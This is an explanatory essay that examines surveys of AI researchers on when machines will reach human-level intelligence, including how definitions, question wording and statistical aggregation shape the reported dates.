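# Expert opinion on when machines will surpass human intelligence, and the two-path picture of what follows

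## What does it mean for machines to surpass human intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that people do by thinking. It began in the 1950s with the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of human intelligence, and promises of human-level machines within a few decades soon followed, as the philosophers Müller and Bostrom recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The machines did not arrive on that schedule. Researchers have polled one another about when they might arrive since at least the early 1970s, when Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, surveyed sixty-seven computer scientists.

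Popular accounts of these forecasts tend to claim that most experts expect machines to surpass human intelligence within about a century, and that the future then takes one of two paths, very good or catastrophic. A 2015 essay on the website Wait But Why makes versions of both claims. It says that for a large part of the scientific community, it is "not a matter of whether we'll hit that tripwire, but when", where the tripwire is the first machine far smarter than any human. It also says that either extinction or a kind of permanent safety from extinction will probably follow.

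Both claims need testing, but in different ways. Surveys provide a partial record of what experts expect, because researchers have repeatedly answered much the same questions. Surveys cannot settle whether only two paths lie ahead, because that depends on arguments about what advanced AI would do.

In its latest survey, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, questioned AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Taken together, the respondents saw an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. That date means little without knowing what the machines would have to do and how the researchers' answers were combined into a single year.

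### From one task to every task

In its weakest sense, "surpassing human intelligence" means beating people at one task. Machines did that long ago in arithmetic and chess, but few people would call a chess program more intelligent than its opponent just because it won. Surveys treat single tasks separately. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 AI Impacts survey that asked about 39 tasks, including folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a good high-school history essay. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to.

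High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is far more demanding. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is itself the advantage, such as acceptance as a juror. Because the definition covers every task, machines that outdid people in law, medicine and mathematics but could not wire a house would fall short. So would a robot that wired houses perfectly at ten times an electrician's wage, since the machines must also be cheaper. A different machine for each task would be enough, so no single system has to do everything.

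Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 gave "high-level machine intelligence" a weaker meaning, a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later thought it might have been better to specify "most". Surveys by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in 2018 and Zhang and colleagues in 2019 used other thresholds, which Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) describes in an appendix.

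| Survey | How much of human work | Standard the machines must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | most professions | at least as good as a typical human |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 99% of the tasks that people currently do for pay | at or above the level of a typical human |
| Zhang and colleagues | more than 90% of economically relevant tasks | better than the median worker at that task in 2019 |
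| AI Impacts | every task | better and cheaper than human workers |

The dates from Müller and Bostrom and from AI Impacts are for different events, though both are called HLMI. The 2042 figure is for the strictest of the four definitions.

AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation qualifies once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Before this question, respondents give forecasts for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Since a job consists largely of tasks, HLMI and FAOL look like nearly the same event, and Grace and colleagues reason that reaching HLMI would seem either to imply FAOL or to put it close. The FAOL wording is slightly looser in one respect,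 because it requires only that the machines "could be built", not that anyone has built them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the term most often in the news, and people use it in different senses. Usually it means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. That excludes physical tasks such as laundry and house wiring, so a system could be AGI well before machines reached HLMI. The outlet Cybernews, which polled 103 researchers in October 2026, defined AGI as matching a well-trained person over a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside the system's original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, some of those researchers answered that AGI already exists and others that nobody can build it. They probably disagree as much about what the term means as about what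 machines can do. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, hinted that his company's new model, Astra, might open the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Whether he was right also depends on which definition one applies.

Superintelligence is the furthest threshold. Bostrom defines it as intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", whereas HLMI requires only that machines be better than people by any margin. Wait But Why distinguishes between superintelligence in speed and in quality. A mind like ours running a million times faster would be superintelligent in speed. A mind superintelligent in quality would have thoughts that people cannot have, much as a chimpanzee could not grasp how people build a skyscraper, however much time it had.

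The AI Impacts questionnaire's closest equivalent to Bostrom's superintelligence is machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". AI Impacts explains the phrase as vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper, so machines that were no more intelligent than people but cost almost nothing would qualify, though they would not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Popular accounts often go straight from a date for human-level AI to the consequences of superintelligence, but the step between them needs an argument. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on what might follow human-level AI, argues that progress is unlikely to stall exactly at the human level, because even if individual models stopped improving, people could run large numbers of them together as collectives or markets. Its low-confidence guess is that AI will either level off short of AGI or pass fairly smoothly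 from AGI into a weak form of superintelligence. The Wait But Why essay did make the step explicit, adding its own estimate of twenty years to a date for human-level AI to get a date for superintelligence.

### Feasible does not mean adopted

The HLMI and FAOL questions both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Suppose engineers build a robot that operates with fewer complications than human surgeons, one of the four jobs listed, and costs hospitals less per operation. Surgery is then fully automatable in AI Impacts' sense, even if regulators have not licensed the robot, hospitals have long contracts with their staff, and every surgeon in the world is still at work. If patients simply prefer a human surgeon, that preference arguably belongs with the juror example among the things respondents are to ignore.

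So a date for HLMI or FAOL is not a forecast of mass unemployment, or of any visible change in hospitals. Two researchers can give the same date even if one expects hospitals to take three years to buy the robot and the other expects thirty. Likewise, full employment among surgeons in some future year would not show that the forecasters had been wrong.

There is little besides analogy to suggest how long the gap between capability and adoption might last. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. It gives ten years as a naive middle estimate for AI, because AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer did in nearly every way, and suggests that AI could help organize its own adoption. This is one writer's estimate based on one earlier technology,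 and the HLMI and FAOL questions do not cover adoption time.

### Reading a 50% date, a median and a mean

A 50% date is the year by which a person or group thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened. One version of the HLMI question asks respondents how many years they expect to pass before the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. If a researcher's answers work out to 2030, 2045 and 2110, she thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive by 2045 as to arrive later or never, and she leaves a 10% chance that it won't have arrived by 2110. It would misreport her answers to say that she predicts human-level AI in 2045.

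A 50% date also doesn't mean that the person is ever close to certain. Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick "never" for each probability separately, so someone could name a year for 50% and tick "never" for 90%. Such a person thinks the event is at least as likely as not, but never puts its probability as high as 90%. The survey's published averages exclude the "never" answers, so they describe only the people who named a year.

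The "within a century" claim is easy to misread to mean that most experts expect human-level AI within a hundred years. The main chart in Our World in Data's article marks the year by which each of 356 experts saw a 50% chance of human-level AI. Most of these years fall within the next century, but an expert whose year falls at the end of it gave human-level AI only an even chance of arriving by then.

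Surveys summarize many answers as one number, usually the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted from lowest to highest, and the mean is the sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose five researchers give the chance of some disaster as 1, 2, 5, 7 and 35%. The median is 5%. The mean is 50 divided by 5, or 10%, twice as high, and nearly all of the difference comes from the person who said 35%. If that person had said 85%, the mean would be 20% and the median would still be 5%.

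Both numbers are correct. The median is the middle respondent's answer, and it stays the same however high the most worried person's estimate is. The mean gives every answer equal weight, which makes sense if any one of the five might be right. But "experts put the risk at 10%" describes this group poorly, because four out of five put it lower.

Outlying dates mostly pull the mean later, because nobody can forecast a first arrival in the past, but they can forecast one arbitrarily far in the future. Müller and Bostrom's form accepted any year up to 5000. If five people answer 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060 and 2500, the median is 2045 and the mean is 2136, which is later than four of the five answers.

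AI Impacts averages probability curves rather than dates. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points (a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and can have a long tail toward later years), then average the curves year by year. The group's 50% date is the year in which the averaged curve crosses one half. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging call for judgment. The group's date can also hide wide disagreement. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 10%, 50% and 90%, their average is 50% and the group's date is 2050, the same as if all three had said 50%.

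### "More likely than not", "will" and "would"

"More likely than not by 2100" covers any probability above one half, so a person can say it and still see a 45% chance that the event won't happen by then. "Will happen by 2100" leaves no room for that doubt. Someone whose 50% date is 2095 supports only the first wording, but a headline writer can turn it into the second by changing a couple of words. Articles also differ in how many experts they say expect such advances. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reports that "most experts" expect strong machine intelligence before the century is over, while The Week's *Rise of the machines* reports that "some AI experts" expect computers to become able to redesign themselves in the next century.

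Then there is the condition. The HLMI question tells respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their answers are about what would happen in a world without, presumably, a nuclear war or a collapse of research funding. The questionnaire does not spell out what counts, and respondents may well differ over whether a legal halt to AI development would. To get from such an answer to a plain forecast one also needs the chance of a disruption:

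P(HLMI) = P(HLMI if no disruption) × P(no disruption) + P(HLMI if disruption) × P(disruption)

A researcher might think HLMI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2100 if science continues without major disruption, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If she also sees a 25% chance of such a disruption before then, her overall probability is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 47.5%. She can truthfully tell the survey, which assumes no such disruption, that HLMI by 2100 is more likely than not, even though she thinks it slightly less likely than not overall.

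Scientific American kept a condition, "assuming current trends continue", but it is stronger than the survey's, because trends can flatten even if science continues without disruption. The FAOL question has no such condition, so strictly speaking a FAOL date should account for possible wars and depressions, while an HLMI date should not. It is hard to know how many respondents notice this difference.

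The AI Impacts survey's questions about outcomes add another assumption: respondents must suppose that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide 100% among good and bad long-run effects. Someone who sees a 50% chance of HLMI ever existing, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad result if it does, would therefore answer 10%, although they see only a 5% chance of reaching that result through HLMI.

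## What dates have surveys of AI researchers produced?

In 1972, Donald Michie polled sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. He asked how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence at the level of an adult human, and most answered fifty or more. Their answers don't show how confident they were, since someone who wrote "fifty" may have been nearly certain or may have been naming the middle of a very wide range. In the summer of 2022, fifty years after the poll, AI Impacts was still asking researchers when such machines would arrive.

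Most later surveys ask for probabilities as well as years, which makes their results easier to interpret. The first few of these surveys went to people at particular conferences or to groups the organizers picked. The larger ones, from 2016 on, mostly went to researchers who had recently published at leading venues.

### Polls of conference-goers and chosen groups

The earliest survey that Grace and colleagues list as a forerunner of their own dates from 2009, when Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence. Most expected human-level AI within the coming decades, but they disagreed strongly about the timing and even the order of particular milestones. The sample was tiny, and people who attend such a conference presumably already believe the goal is within reach.

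Müller and Bostrom surveyed a wider group in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to attendees of conferences on the theory of AI and on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field, and 170 people replied. The median dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group, and the median date for a 90% chance was 2075. These dates are for a weaker definition of HLMI than the one AI Impacts uses.

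Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The median respondent saw a 50% chance that within 25 years, by 2043, AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people currently do for pay, and that within 50 years, by 2068, it would be able to do 99% of them. A survey that uses the 90% threshold can therefore produce a date 25 years earlier than one that uses 99%, even though its respondents are no more optimistic. AI Impacts uses a higher threshold than either, "every task".

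Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that the dates varied by conference. People at the one meeting devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at the two general ones. That is some reason to discount the 2009 poll, whose respondents all came from a meeting devoted to human-level AI.

### Surveys of published authors

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers chosen for their publications rather than their conference attendance. They wrote to 2,652 people whose work had appeared the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 524 took part. Those contacted for the first time gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Their threshold, more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, is close to the lower of Gruetzemacher's two, yet the date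 is seventeen years later than the 2043 his respondents gave a year earlier. The two surveys differ in both wording and respondents, so it is hard to say what explains the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and matched 49 of them individually with their earlier answers. Comparing the same people's answers is a more reliable way to tell whether researchers change their minds, because differences in who replied can't move the average. The panel's 50% date moved later, from 2062 to 2076. With only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant and may be noise, but it gives no sign that researchers were growing more optimistic about timing in the late 2010s.

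AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, asking published researchers the HLMI question four times in nearly identical wording. The set of respondents has grown and changed between surveys.

The 2016 survey went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported the results the next year. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts repeated the survey with people who had published at the same two conferences in 2021. It contacted a random half of them because another research team was surveying the other half. For the October 2023 survey, it added four venues (the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*) and offered each participant $50 or a charitable donation. The December 2024 survey covered the same six venues. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses,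 of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | Researchers who took part | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts keeps its questionnaires short by giving each participant a random selection of the questions, so each date comes from only some of the participants. In 2023, the HLMI forecast drew on 1,714 answers and gave a 50% date of 2047. Another 774 people were asked about full automation of labor instead, and their 50% date was 2116. Quoting 2047 as the survey's only answer therefore leaves out the later result. Adamczewski, who pooled the answers to both questions, put the chance that all tasks or occupations can be automated at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

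Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey and Grace and colleagues give 2060, though both dates come from the same answers. In its first write-up, from August 2022, AI Impacts put the time to a 50% chance at 36.6 years, rounded it to 37 and added it to 2022 to get 2059. Grace and colleagues later printed 2060 but still described the 2022 forecast as 37 years away. The survey ran from June to August, so 37 years on is the middle of 2059, and a small difference in rounding or data cleaning would be enough to move the result into 2060. The discrepancy matters only because the famous thirteen-year drop becomes twelve years when measured from 2059.

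### How to read the series

In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for human-level AI has drawn closer over time, contrary to the common complaint that it always stays the same distance away. Between 2016 and 2022 the date hardly moved, so the time remaining shrank by eight years in six, roughly as it would if researchers had a date in mind and simply got closer to it. After 2022 the date itself moved earlier, and by the end of 2024 it was 18 years away, less than half the distance of eight years before.

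The 2023 aggregate forecast also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, two years earlier than in the 2022 forecast. Like the 50% dates, this figure comes from averaging all the respondents' curves, so it doesn't mean that the typical respondent saw a one-in-ten chance. If HLMI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that will be little evidence against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

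Individual answers vary very widely around each date. Grace and colleagues plot a random sample of them, and the curves range from near-certainty within a few years to hardly any chance this century. The margin of error around the average is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because nearly four times as many people took part. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but individual opinions remain as far apart as before.

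In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. Both groups publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, so the difference probably has little to do with technical information.

AI Impacts also checked some respondents' forecasts against their experience by asking how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If an area covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take twenty more at the same speed. For the median respondent in 2023, this calculation gave 19 years, not far from the 24 years that the direct question produced. Ignoring acceleration can make the estimate too long, and 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half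 of their time there, against 17% who said it had been faster in the first. Looking at a single area can make it too short, because reaching human level in machine translation, for example, is much less than reaching it in every task. Since these errors could offset each other, the agreement between 19 and 24 should not be treated as confirmation of either number.

### The thirteen-year drop between 2022 and 2023

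The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months. The date for full automation of labor moved forty-eight years earlier in the same fourteen months. Such large changes in so short a time need an explanation, either in what happened in AI or in how AI Impacts ran the surveys.

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. Grace and colleagues compared the answers of respondents in each survey year who had named years for given probabilities. They used a test that excludes the most extreme answers, so that a few wild guesses can't decide the result. If opinion had not changed, a gap that large would appear about once in ten thousand times.

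The change in the sample is a more serious worry, since the 2023 survey included researchers from four venues that the 2022 survey had left out. If those researchers expected earlier dates, the average would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. But 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, and their opinions were very similar to the full sample's, so the new venues explain little of the drop. Still, the same kinds of NeurIPS and ICML researchers may not have replied in both years. Excitement about AI in 2023 may have led some people to reply who would have ignored the invitation a year earlier, though AI Impacts kept its emails vague about the topic to limit this sort of effect.

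The questionnaire also changed slightly. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists some changes from 2022 to the order and flow of the questions. Question order can affect answers, and nobody can now tell how much it did here. The team also changed how it treated people who answered "never". In 2022 it replaced "never" with the latest year that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with a hundred million years. That would, if anything, have pushed the 2023 date later.

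The remaining explanation is the events of the year. Grace and colleagues describe the months before the 2023 survey as an eventful time of broad progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the 2022 survey had closed. In the spring of 2023, two public letters about the dangers of AI drew wide attention, and governments began to discuss regulation. These events probably affected researchers' expectations, and I know of no other explanation that fits the timing as well. But this is still an inference from timing, because the two surveys used separate samples and most people who answered in 2023 had not answered an earlier survey.

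ChatGPT was evidence of what the technology could do, and it also put AI at the center of public conversation, which can change what people find plausible. Either effect could have moved the dates. The forecast time until HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the time until full automation of labor fell from 142 years to 93. Both fell by about a third, although the two questions produce very different dates. That looks more like a general change of outlook than a new estimate of particular obstacles.

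Forecasts for single tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, and the average change was one year. Most of these tasks were only a few years off, so they had less room to move. But if ChatGPT had taught researchers that machines were improving faster than they thought, they should have brought forward the tasks closest to its abilities fairly consistently, and a third of the tasks moved the other way. Oddly, of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had already asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023, while HLMI, which includes all of them, had an earlier one.

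Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The others probably gave something close to a first impression, which an eventful year can change quickly. The later survey's date may still be a better estimate than the one from 2022.

### The 2024 survey and what has happened since

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports the results of AI Impacts' latest survey. The 2042 date comes from Portfolio's summary of the findings. If it is right, the 50% date moved another five years earlier in the fourteen months after the 2023 survey. That shift is less than half the size of the previous one, but still much faster than any between 2016 and 2022. It also makes the 2023 result harder to dismiss as a brief reaction to ChatGPT, since the date would probably have moved later again once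 such a reaction faded.

All of these answers date from December 2024, before companies released their 2025 and 2026 models. A news report can correctly call 2042 "the latest expert forecast" because no larger or more careful survey has replaced it, but the opinions in it are almost two years old. The date moved a long way in the fourteen months after the summer of 2022, so it could have moved substantially again since December 2024. Nobody knows whether the same people would now say 2035, 2042, or something later.

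The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is more recent but much weaker evidence. According to Playtech, 22.3% of the poll's 103 respondents said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, which adds up to about two thirds. While 19.4% thought current methods were enough to reach AGI, 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some respondents evidently expect that breakthrough soon.

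These figures are not directly comparable with the AI Impacts dates. Cybernews asked about AGI, which is a lower bar than HLMI, and asked for a time span rather than probabilities. Its sample of 103 was also small, and respondents needed only to have published or contributed to a paper on AI, even one that had not been reviewed. The poll is consistent with a further shift toward earlier dates since 2024, but it cannot establish one.

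### From human level to superintelligence

Several of the surveys also asked what would happen after machines reached human level. Müller and Bostrom wrote that their respondents expected AI to move on to superintelligence "in less than 30 years". Assuming high-level machine intelligence exists, the median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and a 75% chance that they would do so within thirty, which leaves a 25% chance of a slower transition or none at all.

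AI Impacts asked a similar question, about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". In 2022 and 2023 the median answers were a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty, compared with 10% and 50% in 2016. Far fewer people answered this question than gave dates for HLMI, with 282 answers in 2023. The thirty-year figure is lower than Müller and Bostrom's, perhaps because "all professions" is a stricter condition than "most". In all these surveys, respondents typically considered a jump within two years unlikely but not negligible.

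It is tempting to add thirty years to the HLMI date and announce that experts expect superintelligence by 2077. The arithmetic doesn't support that. Take the 2023 medians at face value, and suppose that the step to vastly better machines takes equally long whenever HLMI arrives. The chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 *and* that vastly better machines follow within thirty years is

0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30

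or 30%. The full chance by 2077 is higher, because HLMI might arrive in 2055, for instance, and the next step might take only ten years. How much higher depends on the shape of both curves, and the survey gives only two points on the second one. At any rate, the two medians by themselves do not show that the respondents thought superintelligence by 2077 more likely than not.

Other respondents estimated how likely it is that, if HLMI exists, machine intelligence will make technological progress dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty in all three surveys (2016, 2022 and 2023). The thirty-year figure is consistent with the lower figure of 60% for vastly better machines, because a dramatic speed-up doesn't require machines that are vastly better than people. A very large number of machines that are slightly better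 and slightly cheaper than human researchers might be enough.

A third group read a short argument for an "intelligence explosion" and rated how likely it was to be broadly correct. The argument says that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In 2023, 29% of respondents called the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported nearly the same shares for 2016. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not, on balance, expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial probability.

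Between 2016 and 2023, researchers brought their forecast for HLMI forward by fourteen years but hardly changed their view of what would follow. Whatever persuaded them that human-level machines were closer seems to have had little effect on how fast they expected progress to be after that.

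## How much do the dates depend on the wording and the arithmetic?

In each of its four surveys, AI Impacts asked some researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). In all four, the FAOL group's date for a 50% chance was more than half a century later than the HLMI group's. The dates below come from Grace and colleagues for the first three surveys and from Portfolio for 2024.

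| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years | FAOL: years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 74 |

The FAOL dates are the less reliable of the two sets. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* put FAOL 122 years away in its text and 120 in its abstract, which is probably why Grace and colleagues print 2136 for that survey in one place and 2138 in another. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so chance may explain some of the movement between surveys, but it can't explain a gap this large that occurs in the same direction four times.

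### Why the gap is strange

Jobs are made up of tasks, so HLMI and FAOL look like nearly the same event. If anything, the slightly looser wording of FAOL should produce the earlier date.

Adamczewski found the gap between HLMI and FAOL in the raw 2023 answers, before any curve fitting. Respondents asked for the number of years until a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Respondents asked for the probability within twenty years gave a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

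### What might explain it

One difference between the questions is the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which only the HLMI group received. It should make HLMI dates earlier, and its effect can be checked roughly. In 2023 the average respondent gave HLMI an 18.3% chance of arriving within ten years and FAOL a 6.0% chance. If the instruction were the only difference between the two questions, then

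P(FAOL) ≥ P(HLMI if no disruption) × P(no disruption)

0.060 ≥ 0.183 × P(no disruption)

and the chance of no disruption could be at most 33%. Researchers would have to believe that a disaster big enough to derail science was twice as likely as not within a decade. Suppose they put it at 10% instead, which is still gloomy. The instruction would then account for a drop from 18.3% to about 16.5%, and most of the gap would remain.

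The questions about particular jobs that come before FAOL seem a better explanation for the later FAOL dates, especially the one where respondents name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated and estimate when that will happen. In 2023 they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or in the natural and social sciences (77). Someone who has just answered that mathematicians' work won't be automatable for 150 years would contradict themselves by saying that every job will be automatable in 40. Respondents in the HLMI group aren't prompted to think of the hardest task.

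The phrase "full automation of labor" can't be the whole cause of the late dates, because respondents in the 2016 survey gave late dates before they reached the FAOL question. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates put HLMI 30 years away, but those in the FAOL group put the automation of a single job, AI researcher, 109 years away. For North America the figures were 74 and 124 years. An AI researcher's work is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do that job. The Asian group also put the automation of *all* jobs at 104 years, five years before AI researchers alone. All jobs can't be automated before one of them is, though with so few answers the inconsistency may be an accident.

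People may give later dates simply because they are thinking about jobs rather than tasks. "Task" suggests something with a clear beginning and end, like transcribing a recording, while "surgeon" suggests a person who also decides whether to operate, notices that something is wrong and answers for the result. Those are tasks too, and the HLMI definition covers them, but a respondent picturing "every task" may not think of them.

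The dates depend heavily on whether the last few tasks are included. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, report that their median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for and would be able to do 60% in ten years. On the same forecasts, getting from 90% to 99% takes as long as getting to 90%. People could therefore give dates many decades apart without changing their minds about the technology if they read "every task" as "nearly every task" but read "all occupations" literally because they have just named the occupation they expect to be automated last.

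Some respondents may also have misread the FAOL question as one about jobs actually disappearing. Even *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the question as emphasizing consequences for employment. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". That is wrong, because respondents were told to think of feasibility, not adoption. Language models drafted most of the report, but the people who checked it missed the mistake, and a researcher hurrying through a questionnaire could easily make it too. This misreading would probably explain only part of a 69-year gap, though, since personal computers took only about twenty years to go from useful to ubiquitous.

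Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio, AI Impacts was still unsure of the cause after the 2024 survey. Everyone who estimated a date for FAOL had first estimated dates for four particular jobs, so the data can't separate the effect of those earlier questions from the effect of asking about jobs in the FAOL question itself. AI Impacts could test this by asking half of the HLMI group about the four jobs first and skipping those questions for half of the FAOL group.

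### Does "within about a century" survive?

The claim holds easily under the HLMI wording. Each of the four 50% dates is within fifty years of its survey. In Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 analysis, the group's forecast reaches 80% by 2110, which is less than a century away.

The claim that researchers expect machines to overtake people within a century was false on the full automation of labor (FAOL) wording in 2016 and 2022, when the 50% date was 120 and then 142 years away. It was true in 2023, when the date was 93 years away, and in 2024, when it was 74. Anyone who made the claim before the autumn of 2023 was relying on the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) question, probably without knowing that the same survey also contained the FAOL question, which had a different answer.

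Readers rarely see the FAOL date. Adamczewski looked at the first twenty papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Adamczewski proposes treating the two questions as different wordings of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight, which puts the 50% date at 2073, well within a century. Pooling stops writers from picking whichever date suits them. But the pooled date is a compromise between two groups who may have had different things in mind, and it would change if AI Impacts added a third wording. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement.

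### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

The HLMI date also depends on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. AI Impacts gives some of them three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asks for the number of years until each. It gives the others three periods and asks for the probability of HLMI within each. For most milestones the periods are 10, 20 and 50 years, but for HLMI the last one is 40 because of a mistake in an early survey, which AI Impacts kept so that results would stay comparable. AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, and each person keeps the same version throughout.

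In 2023, the 875 people who answered in years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the 837 who answered in probabilities put it 34 years away. The two versions should give the same result, because both ask respondents to mark three points on one curve. If AI Impacts had used only one version, its headline date would have been 2040 or 2057 instead of 2047.

The median raw answers show the same split:

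| Given to the respondent | Median answer for HLMI |
|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years |
| 50% chance | 20 years |
| 90% chance | 50 years |
| within 10 years | 10% |
| within 20 years | 30% |
| within 40 years | 50% |

One group gives a 50% chance within twenty years, and the other gives 30%. All six medians are round numbers, and many people probably had no date in mind and chose a number that looked reasonable. Someone making up a number of years may start small, while someone asked about "within 40 years" may feel that 50% is a safe answer. This explanation is a guess that the surveys do not test.

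The effect also appears for nearer, more ordinary events, as Adamczewski shows for the job of retail salesperson. Among people asked for the probability that machines could do the job by 2043, half answered 50% or less. Among people asked for the year when that probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found the same pattern in all its forecasting questions and in its pilot studies. Earlier forecasting research had documented such differences too, but gave no clear guidance on which version produces better forecasts. The paper therefore averaged the results of the two versions, and AI Impacts has done the same since. This is sensible when it's unclear which version is right, but it means the published date depends partly on the decision to give each version to about half of the sample.

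### From three answers to one curve

To get a single date out of these answers, AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's three points and then averages the curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches out in time. A computer tries different values until the curve passes as close as possible to the three points, meaning that the sum

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

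is as small as it can be, where each *p* is a probability from the respondent, *t* is the year that goes with it and *F* is the height of the curve in that year.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two points but usually not three. Most of the fits are tolerable, but Adamczewski judged more than 15% of them extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced all the fits with curves that pass through all three points, the group's forecast hardly changed.

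Averaging the curves year by year matters more, because it decides where the 50% date of a divided group falls.

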